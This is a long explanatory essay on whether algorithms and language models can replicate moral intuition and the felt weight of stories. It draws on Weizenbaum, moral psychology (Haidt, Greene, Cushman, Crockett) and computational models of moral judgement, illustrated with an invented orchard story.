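# Whether algorithms can reproduce moral intuition and the felt weight of stories

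## What the claim says and what "replicate" could mean

A moral intuition is a moral judgement or impression that arises without conscious inference. Many people accept that a computer program can look up a moral rule or add up the consequences of an act, but deny that it can have moral intuitions or grasp why an event in a story matters. Versions of this view have been in print since at least the 1970s. Its defenders and critics often argue about different claims, because "replicate" and "algorithm" can each mean several things.

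In a short story invented for this example, an old man promises a dying neighbour that he will look after her pear orchard until her daughter comes home from abroad. The daughter stays away for eleven years, during which he sells his own field to pay for the orchard's water and turns down a room in his son's house, two hundred miles away, where his grandchildren are growing up. When the daughter finally arrives, he gives her the key, tells her that the gate sticks in wet weather, and walks home. A reader who gets to the line about the gate has to put the book down for a moment, while a program that processes the same text prints only the word "admirable".

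The reader agrees with the program's word, but the program may still lack something. It may only have matched "promise" with "kept", in which case it would have printed the same word for a kept promise to burn down a barn. It may be able to handle the barn case correctly and still feel nothing about the scene at the gate. Or it may lack nothing that matters for labelling acts. A fact that settles one of these possibilities can leave the others open.

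### A family of claims

The claim has no standard statement. Byers and Schleifer, a mathematician and a moral theorist, give one of the blunter versions in their 2010 magazine article *Mathematics, Morality & Machines*. They argue that judgment "is not an algorithmic, rule-based procedure", so computers are not capable of it. Their model is the card game bridge, in which the best players rely partly on "table feel", the ability to notice other players' tiny hesitations. They think moral life works the same way. A class of children will agree that all cruelty is wrong, but it is harder for them to see whether a particular punishment was cruel, and they can't settle that by applying another rule. Byers and Schleifer conclude that a computer can do morality, "but not the human varieties".

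That is a smaller claim than it first looks, since it allows that a machine might give sensible verdicts in some inhuman way. But the two were also convinced that programmers would never get computers to simulate human linguistic competence, because no computer has anything like the experiences of a small child. As a forecast about the text computers can produce, this has failed, since current systems write fluent prose on almost any subject. That fluency is not evidence for or against the claim that computers lack such experiences.

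Angus Fletcher, a literary scholar, made the companion claim about stories in *Why Computers Will Never Write Good Novels*, published in Nautilus in 2021. He wrote that computers "cannot read or write literature at all", and never will. He argues that stories are chains of cause and effect, while the part of a computer that does its reasoning, the arithmetic logic unit, works only with AND, OR and NOT and with equations. Causation runs one way, but an equation reads the same in both directions, so he concludes that a computer cannot follow or make a plot, and that the "word soups" it produces leave readers unmoved. Fletcher treats the human brain as a machine too, and attributes the difference to the structure of the neuron, expressly not to emotion, soul or consciousness.

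The argument seems weakest in its step from the hardware to the program. A program that runs on AND, OR and NOT gates can store the information that the old man sold his field because of the promise, and not the other way round, and can use that information in further calculations. Ink has no causal direction either, yet it can record a plot. Literary scholars have disputed the argument. The blog post *Can computers do narrative?* (2022) lists a longer version by Fletcher in the journal *Narrative*, a response there by Jon Chun and Katherine Elkins, and Fletcher's reply.

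### Weizenbaum's contrast

The best-known ancestor of these claims is Joseph Weizenbaum's 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Weizenbaum was a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, the first chatbot, which played a psychotherapist by applying fairly simple rules to whatever the user typed.

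Ben Tarnoff explains the contrast between calculation and judgment in a profile for The Guardian (2023). Calculation is quantitative and reaches a decision through a technical procedure. Judgment is a choice guided by values, which people acquire by living with mothers, childhoods, bodies and an unconscious. A computer has no such history, so Weizenbaum thought it had nothing from which to form values. The summary in Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* describes the same distinction as one between deciding, which can ultimately be programmed, and choosing, which is the product of judgment.

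Weizenbaum's contrast between judging and calculating applies to people as well as machines. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces it to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quoted as saying that the makers of American policy "did not judge; they calculated". People were already calculating where they ought to judge, and Weizenbaum feared that computers would entrench this failing.

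His main conclusion was also about what people ought to do with computers. He said that the relevant issues were ethical and that questions beginning with "can" would not settle them. He accepted that a computer might reach correct decisions in a court or a clinic, "but always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in David Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024). So the earlier version of the claim was not mainly a prediction that machines would give wrong answers.

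Weizenbaum's contrast between calculation and judgment has two lasting difficulties. The political theorist Ian Angus raised one early, in *Wisdom and Machines* (1979), his review of the book. He complained that Weizenbaum had concentrated on calculation and its defects without saying what judgment is. If judgment is simply whatever calculation is not, then "computers cannot judge" is true by definition and provides no information about computers. The other difficulty comes from Weizenbaum's own view of people. In 1967 he had argued that no human being can fully understand another, since each has a private history that the other does not share. If people can judge each other's conduct even though their different histories limit their understanding, a further argument is needed to show why a machine's different history would prevent it from judging.

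Weizenbaum wavered on how permanent the barrier was. He wrote that people "do not now have any ways of making computers wise", which allows that they might find ways later. He also wrote that the intelligence of computers must always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History), which leaves less room for change. Front Porch Republic's essay on him, *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), still contrasts a computer's calculation, which ends in a binary decision, with a human being's judgment, which ends in a moral choice.

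### Intuition, felt sense and the weight of a story

Defenders of the claim usually say that algorithms lack moral intuition, a term that psychologists and philosophers use differently. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose 2001 article influenced much later work, meant by it a moral judgement that appears suddenly in consciousness, with a feeling of good or bad, and without any awareness of having gone through steps to reach it. Such steps may still have happened outside the person's awareness. Psychologists disagree about how these judgements form, and some of their theories describe a process that a computer could in principle run.

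Philosophical intuitionists, such as W. D. Ross in the 1930s, meant something else by "intuition". Ross held that certain general moral truths, for example that a promise gives one a reason to keep it, are self-evident to a mature person who thinks about them carefully enough. These truths need no proof, though recognising them may take time. Intuition in this sense is a source of justification. The psychologist's sense also covers prejudice, including a flash of disgust at a stranger's accent if the person experiences it as a moral judgement. A program that perfectly reproduced people's quick moral reactions would reproduce the prejudices among them, and doing so would not show that it had access to any moral truth.

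"Felt sense" is Eugene Gendlin's term for a bodily awareness of what a situation means before one has words for it. Gendlin was an American philosopher and psychotherapist. For example, a traveller leaves for the airport with a nagging sense that she has forgotten something. She considers the passport, then the stove, but neither seems right. When she thinks of the right thing, something in her body loosens. Her unease had enough content for her to reject the wrong answers, though she could not have stated it. The reader who stops at the gate may be in this condition. Asked what is so affecting, he might try "the man is loyal" and find it true but inadequate. He might try "he wasted those years" and find it closer, though he does not quite believe it.

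Two more terms distinguish what belongs to the story from the reader's moral response. *Narrative weight* is a reader's sense that an event in a story matters, beyond the information it conveys. The line about the gate conveys only that a gate sticks. It has weight because an old man has opened that gate for eleven years and offers this, of all things, as his report on them. *Moral resonance* is a person's felt response to a story pattern as morally significant. A clue in a detective story may have great narrative weight but no moral resonance.

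The patterns are called archetypes, figures or plots that recur across many stories, such as the sacrifice, the betrayer or the faithful steward. The psychiatrist Carl Jung attributed the recurrence to a collective unconscious, an inherited layer of the mind that disposes all people to form similar images. The critic Northrop Frye, in *Anatomy of Criticism* (1957), used archetypes without this explanation, which he thought literary criticism did not need. For Frye, an archetype is a recurring image that connects one work with another, and readers recognize it because they know other works. Frye's archetypes are in the texts, so a system that has processed many texts has at least the right material for learning them. If Jung was right, the texts are only traces of something inherited, and a machine that had processed every one of them might still lack what makes the faithful steward resonate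 with a person.

### Algorithms, probabilities and language models

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that leads from an input to an output, each definite enough to be carried out without discretion. Long division is an algorithm. Weizenbaum's generation also spoke of an "effective procedure", which Angus explains as a set of rules that guarantees that the machine's successive states conform to the desired process. A very crude algorithm could label the orchard story by printing "admirable" if a character makes a promise and keeps it.

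A probabilistic model assigns probabilities to possible outcomes, given some input. Its builder usually does not choose the numbers inside it by hand and fits them to examples instead. Here is a toy version for moral labels:

$$P(\text{admirable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2p + c - 4h)}}$$

Let $p$ be 1 if the character keeps a promise, $c$ be 1 if doing so requires a great sacrifice from him, and $h$ be 1 if it seriously harms somebody else; otherwise each is 0. Suppose the weights 2, 1 and −4 came from fitting the formula to thousands of stories that people had labelled. In the orchard story, $p$ and $c$ are 1 and $h$ is 0, so the sum in the exponent is 3 and the model gives "admirable" a probability of about 0.95. If the old man had promised to burn down an enemy's barn, and had done it at an equal sacrifice, the sum would be −1 and the probability about 0.27.

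Running this formula is still following an algorithm, even though nobody wrote a rule about when promises bind. Byers and Schleifer infer that judgment is not algorithmic from the premise that it is not rule-based, but this follows only if "rule" covers any arithmetic whatever. They also argue that an algorithm can only work in a domain free of conflict and ambiguity, which morality is not. The toy model is a small counterexample to the part about conflict, since it holds a consideration for an act and one against it without producing a contradiction. Real moral considerations may not add up this way, and many philosophers doubt that any finite set of principles could capture how they combine.

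One version of the claim does cover statistical methods. An essay published in or before 2018 by CCCB Lab, the online magazine of a cultural centre in Barcelona, holds that no algorithm can at present capture moral intuition, whether it works from explicit rules or from what the essay calls "statistics of semblance". Its example is the photograph of Kim Phúc, the nine-year-old girl who ran naked from a napalm attack in Vietnam. In 2016 an automatic system at Facebook classified the photograph as possible pornography, and the company removed it from a Norwegian journalist's account. The essay argues that to see why the picture is a denunciation of war, one has to understand what a soldier is and how a child feels when fire falls from the sky, and that comparing images by the skin they show leaves all of this out. This is a fair diagnosis of the classifier, but it is weaker as evidence about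 all statistical systems, including those that have much more than an image to work with. The author seems to know this, since he declares himself agnostic about the future and sees no reason in principle why a machine could not one day rival human capacities.

A language model is a probabilistic model of text with billions of adjustable numbers, where the toy formula has three. Its developers take an enormous body of writing and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They then train a neural network, a layered web of simple calculations, to predict each token from the tokens before it. Its predictions are worthless at first, but after each batch of text the training procedure slightly adjusts every number to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. After enough training, the network can continue most texts plausibly. The developers usually train it further,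 on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, so that it behaves as an assistant. Nobody writes a formula for "admirable". If the finished model calls the old man admirable, it does so because of patterns in what people have written about promises, old age and land, together with whatever the later training added.

Weizenbaum described a computer's decision as "a logical process which could have only one outcome". A language model also works by calculation, but the description fits it awkwardly because it computes probabilities for many possible next words, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

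### Four readings of "replicate", and a fifth question

Someone who says that a program cannot replicate moral intuition may mean that it cannot give *the same verdicts* as people. On this reading, the crude rule about kept promises succeeds with the orchard and fails with the barn, while the toy model succeeds with both. The general question is how often, and over what range of cases, a program agrees with people. This is also called moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs by whatever process.

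Many people think that matching human verdicts is not enough to replicate moral intuition. In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, an essay on what it would take for a machine to think about what is good, Sparks points out that a machine trained to predict those verdicts would only be copying the judgements of imperfect people at one time and place. In his example, an act may be right because it keeps a promise, but "right" cannot just mean "keeps a promise", since everybody recognises that keeping one is sometimes wrong. A system that treats the two as equivalent misunderstands what "right" means, however many of its labels are correct.

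Others mean that a program cannot reach its verdicts by *a similar process*. Byers and Schleifer's remarks on bridge are most naturally read this way, since they allow that a machine might play, but not in the way a human plays. Whether two processes count as similar depends on the level at which they are described. No program resembles a reader at the level of cells and transistors, but some programs and some readers may well both compare a new case with a great many earlier ones and respond to the overall likeness. Anyone who makes this form of the claim needs to specify the level they mean, and published work often leaves this out.

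Replication could also mean that the program responds to *the same reasons* as a reader. We can test for this by changing the orchard story. Suppose the neighbour's daughter had written every spring to beg the old man to sell up and go to his grandchildren. Or suppose he stayed only because he hoped to inherit the land. Each of these changes affects a reader's admiration, but changing the pears to plums does not. If the program's label also shifts in the first two cases but not the third, then it depends on morally relevant considerations, at least as far as these changes can show. Such dependence is moral competence, as distinct from performance. Outputs alone may not be enough to distinguish competence from a good imitation.

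The CCCB Lab author relies on this demand in his opening example, in which a judge convicts a man because of his first name, age, neighbourhood and school grades. The author thinks this would be incompatible with justice even if the method always identified the guilty. Weizenbaum makes the same complaint in his remark about correct decisions made on unacceptable bases. Sparks goes further and holds that judging requires being able to step back from one's own motives and ask whether it would be good to act on them. He doubts that a program built to maximise a fixed reward can do this, but he sees no reason to think it impossible to build a machine that could.

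Finally, people may mean that a program cannot have *the same felt experience* as a person who reaches the line about the gate and stops.

A person can satisfy one of these readings without satisfying another, which is some reason to distinguish them for machines too. A teacher who has marked forty essays on the orchard story in one afternoon no longer feels anything at the gate, but she can still say why the old man's conduct is admirable and which changes to the plot would make it less so. Another reader weeps because his grandfather grew pears, hardly because of the promise, and has little grasp of why the old man's conduct is admirable.

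A fifth question is whether a program can *produce the effect* in a reader. Fletcher answered no. If a language model had written the orchard story and a reader had put it down at the gate, Fletcher's answer would be wrong for that story, but that would not show whether the model felt anything. Weizenbaum saw a version of this with ELIZA when his secretary, a few moments into a conversation with the program, asked him to leave the room. A modest set of rules had been enough to give her a sense of privacy. Conversely, a machine with a rich inner life, if there could be one, might write dull stories.

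The original claim gets much of its force from conflating "moral intuition cannot be modelled" with "moral intuition cannot be felt by a machine". The first means that no computable description captures which stories evoke moral intuition, how strongly they do so, and which changes to a story would make the intuition go away. The second means only that running such a description would not produce the experience, just as a computer can model a storm without producing rain. Someone can be quite sure that no machine will ever feel the weight of the gate and still accept that a program might predict the line at which each reader will put the book down.

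The claim about modelling is much the stronger of the two, so it needs stronger support. Its defender has to rule out every possible program, including trained ones whose inner workings nobody can restate as moral principles. Showing that no short list of principles would work is not enough. Byers and Schleifer argue for this stronger claim mostly from the shortcomings of rules. Weizenbaum's points about mothers, bodies and childhood bear more directly on the weaker one. A program that reliably picked out the line about the gate, and could tell which changes to the earlier pages would remove its effect, would count heavily against the stronger claim but would not affect the weaker one.

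## How moral intuitions are learned, and whether that is computation

The claim that no program could model moral intuition depends partly on how people acquire their intuitions. Since 2001, psychologists have proposed several accounts, some precise enough to run on a computer. The accounts differ on how much of an intuition a person learns and what the brain stores afterward.

### Judgements that people cannot explain

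Haidt's best-known example is a story about Mark and Julie, an adult brother and sister who decide to have sex once, hoping it will bring them closer. They use several forms of birth control, and things turn out well. The psychologist Joshua Greene recounts in *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017) that people who hear the story typically feel disgust and condemn the pair, and stand by their judgment even while struggling to give a coherent reason. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. It supports his social intuitionist model, in which intuition comes first and reasoning mostly comes afterwards, to defend the verdict to other people. People can still change one another's minds, but mostly by saying something that gives the other person a new intuition.

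People follow many rules that they cannot state. Most English speakers would say "a big red barn" and not "a red big barn", but few could explain the order. Likewise, someone who is sure of a moral verdict but cannot say why may be following a rule that could be programmed. John Mikhail, a legal scholar, built a theory of moral judgement on this comparison with grammar.

Much of the evidence comes from the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. A large majority of people accept diverting the trolley, but only a small minority accept pushing the man. Greene notes that people in many cultures share this pattern, although nobody seems to teach it to them and very few can justify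 it.

Mikhail proposed that people are born with a universal moral grammar. Its unconscious rules turn a description of events into a structure of acts, goals and side effects, and the verdict depends on that structure. On the footbridge, the man's body stops the trolley, so harming him is the means of saving the five. At the switch, the five would be just as safe if the side track were empty, so the death there is a side effect. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give a more ordinary example, in which someone raises a hand and hits a person who has just got up from her chair. Observers may judge this much more harshly if the aim was to hit her than if it was to show eagerness to answer a question.

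If Mikhail is right, moral intuition follows rules that people lack access to. His theory explains how a person turns a story into a structure of acts and outcomes. But as the neuroscientist Molly Crockett points out in *Models of morality* (2013), it has no biologically plausible mechanism by which the brain attaches values to those acts and outcomes and combines those values into a verdict.

Greene explains the trolley results with a dual-process theory. An automatic emotional response opposes harming somebody at close quarters, while a slower, controlled process favours saving the larger number. The switch case mainly engages the second process, while the footbridge case brings the two into conflict. Cushman (2013) reviews the evidence. People take longer to approve of sacrificing one person for five when they are also doing a second mental task. Patients with damage to the ventromedial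 prefrontal cortex, a region that seems to bring feeling into decisions, are more likely than others to approve of it. A drug that raises serotonin levels makes people less likely to approve. All three effects are specific to cases like the footbridge.

Cushman accepts that there are two processes but thinks "emotion against reason" describes them badly. To favour saving the five, a person has to care whether they live, because knowing that five is more than one doesn't by itself move anyone to act. The gut reaction requires a good deal of information processing to distinguish the footbridge case from the switch case. Experiments show that it responds to whether the agent's own bodily force moves the victim and whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

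### How an act comes to feel wrong

Cushman's alternative comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards and punishments. A *model-based* learner builds up a map of which actions lead to which results, and searches it for the action with the best expected outcome. This resembles ordinary planning. A *model-free* learner has no map. It keeps one number for each action in each kind of situation, and revises that number after every try:

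$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha(r - V)$$

Here $V$ is the stored value of the action, $r$ is the reward or punishment that followed it this time, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The difference $r - V$ is the prediction error, the amount by which the result was better or worse than the stored value. The learner moves $V$ a fraction $\alpha$ of the way toward $r$.

Suppose the old man in the orchard story broke three promises as a boy. Each time something unpleasant followed, such as a friend's tears or his father's silence, and each counts as −10. The stored value of breaking a promise starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After the first broken promise the value is 0 + 0.2(−10 − 0) = −2. After the second it is −2 + 0.2(−10 + 2) = −3.6, and after the third it is −3.6 + 0.2(−10 + 3.6) = −4.88. This value can remain even if he forgets all three occasions. If he broke more promises with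 the same result, it would keep falling towards −10 in smaller and smaller steps.

Sixty years later the neighbour's daughter writes, begging him to sell the orchard and join his grandchildren. Breaking his promise would now leave everyone alive better off, so a model-based calculation that counted only their welfare would favour it. But the stored value of breaking a promise is still −4.88, because the formula uses only past results. Leaving feels like a betrayal, although he can't name anyone it would hurt. If he left anyway and it went wonderfully, with an $r$ of +10, the value would rise only to about −1.9, and breaking another promise would still feel somewhat wrong.

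Rats show the same pattern. An experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, feeds it away from the lever until it loses interest in food, then returns it to the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again even though it no longer wants the food, and under others it doesn't, which suggests that rats have both kinds of learning.

Cushman's evidence from humans includes an experiment in which people carried out pretend harms, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted, a sign of aversion, more than when they watched someone else do the same thing or made a similar nonviolent movement. Nobody expected an injury, so the aversion seems to be to the act itself. In later studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife also tended to condemn sacrificing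 one person to save several, even when they answered the two questionnaires two years apart. Being upset by seeing a footballer break his leg predicted that condemnation weakly at best.

This could explain moral dumbfounding. A stored value carries no record of where it came from, so a person who relies on one has a strong feeling but no argument. Since the simpler of the two algorithms would be expected to produce this inability to give reasons, it need not be a sign of something beyond algorithms. The case of Mark and Julie needs further explanation, because hardly anybody has learned about incest by trial and error. Crockett suggests that people can also acquire such values by watching others, being taught, or imagining the consequences.

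Crockett reached a similar theory independently and added a third system, which she calls Pavlovian. It produces fixed reflexes, such as holding back from action when expecting something terrible. In her theory, each system assigns values to the possible actions. The brain adds up these values and turns the totals into probabilities of choosing each action, using a formula much like the one in the toy model of the orchard story. Pushing a man off a bridge and dropping him through a trapdoor have the same result, but pushing people has a worse history of punishment and brings screams and frightened faces more vividly to mind, so it gets a lower total value.

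She also suggests why a means might seem worse than a side effect. If the five lives have a value of 5 and the one death a value of −1, a full search of the consequences totals 4 in either case. But suppose the search stops by reflex at anything horrible. If the death is a side effect, it is on a separate branch, and cutting that branch leaves the full 5 for the lives saved. If the death is the means, the saved lives are further along the same branch, so cutting it removes them too and leaves 0. Crockett offers this as a possibility, but it shows how a shortcut in a search could produce a distinction that philosophers have debated for decades.

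One objection to the whole approach is that people learn to avoid many actions without thinking them immoral (Ayars 2016). They learn from pain not to touch a hot stove, for example, but they don't condemn touching one. So moral judgement must involve something more than stored values, and neither the formula nor the rat example identifies what that is. Ayars also found little evidence for one of the theory's central predictions, that people with different histories of reward and punishment will make different moral judgements, other things being equal. More recently, Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others*, had people learn to avoid electric shocks for themselves and for a stranger, and found that they relied more on model-free learning when the stranger was at risk. This gives the theory limited support,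 because it connects stored values with avoiding harm but not yet with judging that harm is wrong.

### Greene and Railton on trusting intuition

If intuitions come from learning, they may contain a great deal of knowledge. The philosopher Peter Railton argues for this in *The affective dog and its rational tale* (2014), against psychologists who treat intuitions as automatic reactions. He describes a defence lawyer who has set out overwhelming evidence but senses that she is losing the jury. She feels she should drop her detached manner and speak from the heart, and when she does, she wins. Her feeling went against her habits and drew on years of courtroom experience that she could not have summarised, so it was not a reflex.

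Railton reads the story of Mark and Julie in the same way. He thinks the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship and were lucky. People who condemn them may be responding to that risk without being able to put it into words. If so, their dumbfounding, or inability to explain their judgment, doesn't mean they are stupid.

Greene grants nearly all of this in his 2017 reply. His disagreement begins with a distinction between how flexibly a person forms an intuition and how flexible that intuition is when she uses it. Someone's horror at pushing a man off a bridge may have developed over years of varied experience. When she has to decide, she can override the horror, but she can't make it go away just because the circumstances are unusual.

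Greene argues that good intuitions need good data, meaning a representative set of cases to learn from, and good training, meaning feedback that fits the values of whoever will judge the results. Learning to fish in the Caribbean may prepare someone for the Mediterranean but not for ice fishing in Manitoba. He thinks our intuitions about the footbridge case also come from unrepresentative experience. In ordinary life, violence against an innocent person nearly always turns out badly, so people learn to recoil from it, but the case stipulates that violence will produce the best result. Greene compares people who trust their recoil to the well-fed rat at its lever, which he imagines claiming that it presses out of duty.

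Bad training is the greater danger in public controversies. People's feelings about abortion or capital punishment adapt to what their own group rewards, so a very sensitive learner may simply become very good at sharing the group's prejudices. Greene illustrates this by changing Railton's courtroom story. In his version, the prosecutor has the same skill as the defence lawyer but is even better attuned to the jury. He plays on the jurors' racial fears without ever mentioning race, and they convict an innocent man.

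Railton acknowledges that "statistical learning and empathy are not magic", and that biased experience will produce biased responses. But he credits affective learning with moral progress, such as the rapid change in American attitudes to same-sex marriage after people discovered that relatives and colleagues were gay. Greene agrees about the cause but doubts that it generalises. Gay children are born into families that are hostile to gay people, so the corrective experience comes from within the family, whereas a white couple with strong racial prejudices will not unexpectedly have a Black child.

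Greene's case against the footbridge intuition is weaker than his case against prejudice. The training data are unrepresentative only if the wrongness of pushing the man depends on results. Someone who thinks it wrong to use a person to stop a trolley, whatever the results, can accept the whole account of how the aversion arose and still deny that it is mistaken. Greene concedes that his own utilitarian verdict also rests on an unproved value judgement, that happiness is good, though he points out that this judgement isn't tied to any particular type of act. Learning theory can explain both convictions without showing which is right. *Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* argues that philosophers who appeal to their moral intuitions must still give a reason to trust them, however sophisticated the learning behind them.

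Greene's two conditions apply to any system that learns this way, whatever it is made of. A program could acquire human prejudices by learning from the same lopsided cases and partisan rewards that people learn from, without copying anyone's verdicts.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Stored values change gradually, but people sometimes seem to learn a moral rule from a few cases. Bayesian models explain this as inference. The learner considers several possible rules, estimates how probable the observed examples would be under each, and shifts belief towards the rules that make them more probable.

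Suppose a girl is learning how to behave around a neighbour's pear tree. A narrow rule forbids four ways of damaging it: breaking the branches, stripping the bark, carving the trunk and picking unripe fruit. A wide rule also forbids four ways of letting it come to harm, such as leaving the gate open to goats or failing to water it in a drought. The girl sees adults scold someone on three occasions, each time for one of the first four acts, so all three examples fit both rules.

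They still favour the narrow one. If the examples are random draws from the conduct that the true rule forbids, each has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. For three examples,

$$\frac{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{narrow})}{P(\text{examples}\mid\text{wide})} = \frac{(1/4)^3}{(1/8)^3} = \frac{1/64}{1/512} = 8.$$

If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now give the narrow one a probability of 8/9, because under the wide rule it would be a coincidence that nobody was ever scolded about the gate. Under this size principle, the narrower of the rules that fit the examples becomes more probable, and its advantage grows with each example.

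The philosopher Shaun Nichols and colleagues used Bayesian reasoning of this kind in 2016. According to *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms* (2019), their work helps explain why people tend to learn moral rules about acts and not about outcomes. The girl ends up distinguishing between doing harm and allowing it, although nobody taught her to and she may not be able to defend the distinction. In Mikhail's theory, an unexplained distinction like this suggests an inborn grammar. In the Bayesian account, it comes from counting, provided the learner can already conceive of both rules.

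The result depends on where the examples come from. If adults scold only what they happen to see, and the goats come at night, the lack of scoldings about the gate is weak evidence for the narrow rule, which is Greene's problem of bad data again. But a single scolding about the gate would eliminate the narrow rule, whereas a stored value would move only a fifth of the way towards its new target.

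Kleiman-Weiner et al. (2017) extend the approach from learning rules to learning how to weigh people's interests. Their learner uses sparse, noisy observations of how people treat family, friends and strangers to infer how much weight those people give to a few abstract principles for counting others' welfare alongside their own. Children also have to learn from sparse and noisy observations.

### Two models that predict verdicts

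A plausible model of moral learning may still fail to predict what people will say about a particular case, so some researchers have written formulas and compared their predictions with people's answers.

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied the thought "What if everybody did that?" In one of their stories, twenty people on holiday by a lake are fishing sustainably when a powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, there is no harm, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use it and knows that nobody else will.

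In one version, none of the others wants the hook. In the other, all nineteen would like it but have held back because they worry about the fish. John's action has the same result in both versions, yet 76% of participants found it acceptable in the first and only 44% in the second. The sample was about 600 people, after the researchers excluded 394 of 1,000 for failing control questions. A theory based only on actual outcomes does not predict this difference. In a further experiment with 250 people, everyone else was interested in the hook but had committed to traditional fishing. In that case, 93% accepted John's action when no number of hooks could harm the fish, and 51% did when too many hooks could harm them.

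The formula compares a world in which nobody acts with one in which everybody who wants to act does so:

$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\tau(U(0)-U(n_i))+\beta}}$$

$U(n)$ is how well the group does if $n$ people use the hook, and $n_i$ is the number who would use it if they felt free to. The number $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference affects the verdict, and $\beta$ sets a general leaning towards acceptance or refusal. The values $\tau = 3$ and $\beta = -2$ are chosen here only for illustration. If $U$ is 0 while the fish survive and −1 if they die out, the probability of "acceptable" is then 0.88 when few people are interested and 0.27 when many are.

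To test the formula, the researchers varied the number of interested people and the point at which the fish would die out. They kept 350 of 700 participants. Of these, 55% accepted John's action whatever the numbers and 18% always rejected it. The other 27% gave answers that varied, and the researchers fitted the formula to that group alone. In that group, acceptance fell most sharply where the number of interested people passed the danger point, as the model predicts. The fit improved when the researchers replaced the idealised $U$ with other participants' ratings of how well things would go. The Akaike information criterion, a score that penalises extra parameters (lower is better), fell from 621 to 609. This compares two versions of the same theory, so it doesn't measure how far the theory beats its rivals. The experiment is good evidence that some people universalise in some situations,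 which is all that Levine and colleagues claim.

Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the result with a story about taking stones from a path. Most gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted stones. Of those who changed their answer, 26 changed it in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite direction.

Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, modelled how an observer works out what someone intended. Their program represents a trolley case as a diagram of choices, effects and values, and finds the plan that would serve the agent best. It then deletes parts of the diagram and checks whether the best plan changes. In the ordinary switch case, deleting the death on the side track changes nothing, because the agent would still divert the trolley to save the five, so the death was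 a side effect. In another case, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will stop only if it hits the man on the loop. Deleting the hit makes diverting the trolley pointless, so the agent must have intended to hit him. Deleting only his death does not change the plan, so the agent did not intend to kill him.

Observers usually don't know what an agent cares about, so the program starts with many possible agents, including a few who want people dead and some who value a brother far above strangers, and keeps those who would have acted as this one did. $P(\text{harm})$ is the proportion of the remaining agents who have a harmful intention. The verdict is a weighted average in which intention counts for 0.8 and the number of lives saved for 0.2. When throwing the switch saves five people and kills one, the model gives a probability of about 0.84 that the act will seem permissible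 if the observer thinks a harmful intention is 5% likely, and about 0.31 if the observer thinks it is 50% likely.

One hundred people recruited online judged eleven arrangements of one, two or five strangers, or the agent's brother, on the two tracks. The correlation between the model and their average answers was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three. Both are very high, but averages hide disagreement between individuals, and eleven variations on one track layout are a narrow test. The loop case, for which the researchers relied on earlier findings, is in one way more impressive, because the distinction between hitting and killing follows from the structure of the diagram without any parameter tuning.

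### From brains to other machines

The results so far suggest that brains produce moral intuitions by physical processes, and that those processes are computations. A computation does not depend on the material that carries it out. Long division, for example, gives the same answer on paper and on a computer. A machine could therefore carry out whatever computation produces moral intuition in a brain.

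The premise that the processes are computations may mean only that a program could predict what the brain will do, just as an astronomer can compute where Mars will be next week even though Mars isn't computing anything. It may also make the stronger claim that the brain itself carries out the computation, with physical states that stand for values and errors and change as the algorithm requires. The models of universalisation and intention support only the weaker claim, since they match people's answers but don't show how the brain produces them.

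Recordings of single brain cells, which Cushman reviews, support the stronger meaning. When monkeys received juice after a visual signal, their dopamine cells at first fired when the juice arrived. Once the signal reliably predicted the juice, the cells fired at the signal instead. An algorithm called temporal difference learning predicts this change. It treats reaching a promising situation as if it were already a reward, so value spreads backwards from the juice to whatever comes before it, and a fully expected reward produces no prediction error. Brain imaging shows similar signals in people, including when the reward is a friendly face or social approval for giving to charity. These findings are direct evidence that brains run something close to a known algorithm for the part of moral learning that involves storing values. It is still an inference that the same process produces moral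 judgments, such as the judgment that breaking a promise is wrong.

If the argument works, it shows that a suitable program exists, which is enough to refute the claim that moral intuition cannot be modelled. It does not show that anyone will find the program or that it would be small enough to run. Anyone who still defends the claim must hold that brains do something no computer could even approximate, and none of the accounts above requires such a process.

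A common reply is that even a good model need not have what it models, just as a simulated storm produces no rain. The universalisation formula can predict what a worried angler will say without any worry about fish. This is right, but whether it rules out intuition in a program depends on what an intuition is. Some simulations do produce the real thing, as when a program that simulates an adding machine produces real sums. If an intuition is a state that classifies an act and inclines its owner towards a verdict, a program that goes through the same steps may have one. Haidt's definition also includes a conscious feeling. The models give no reason to think that a program has that feeling, so the reply succeeds to that extent. It does not settle whether a program can reach the same verdicts for the same reasons.

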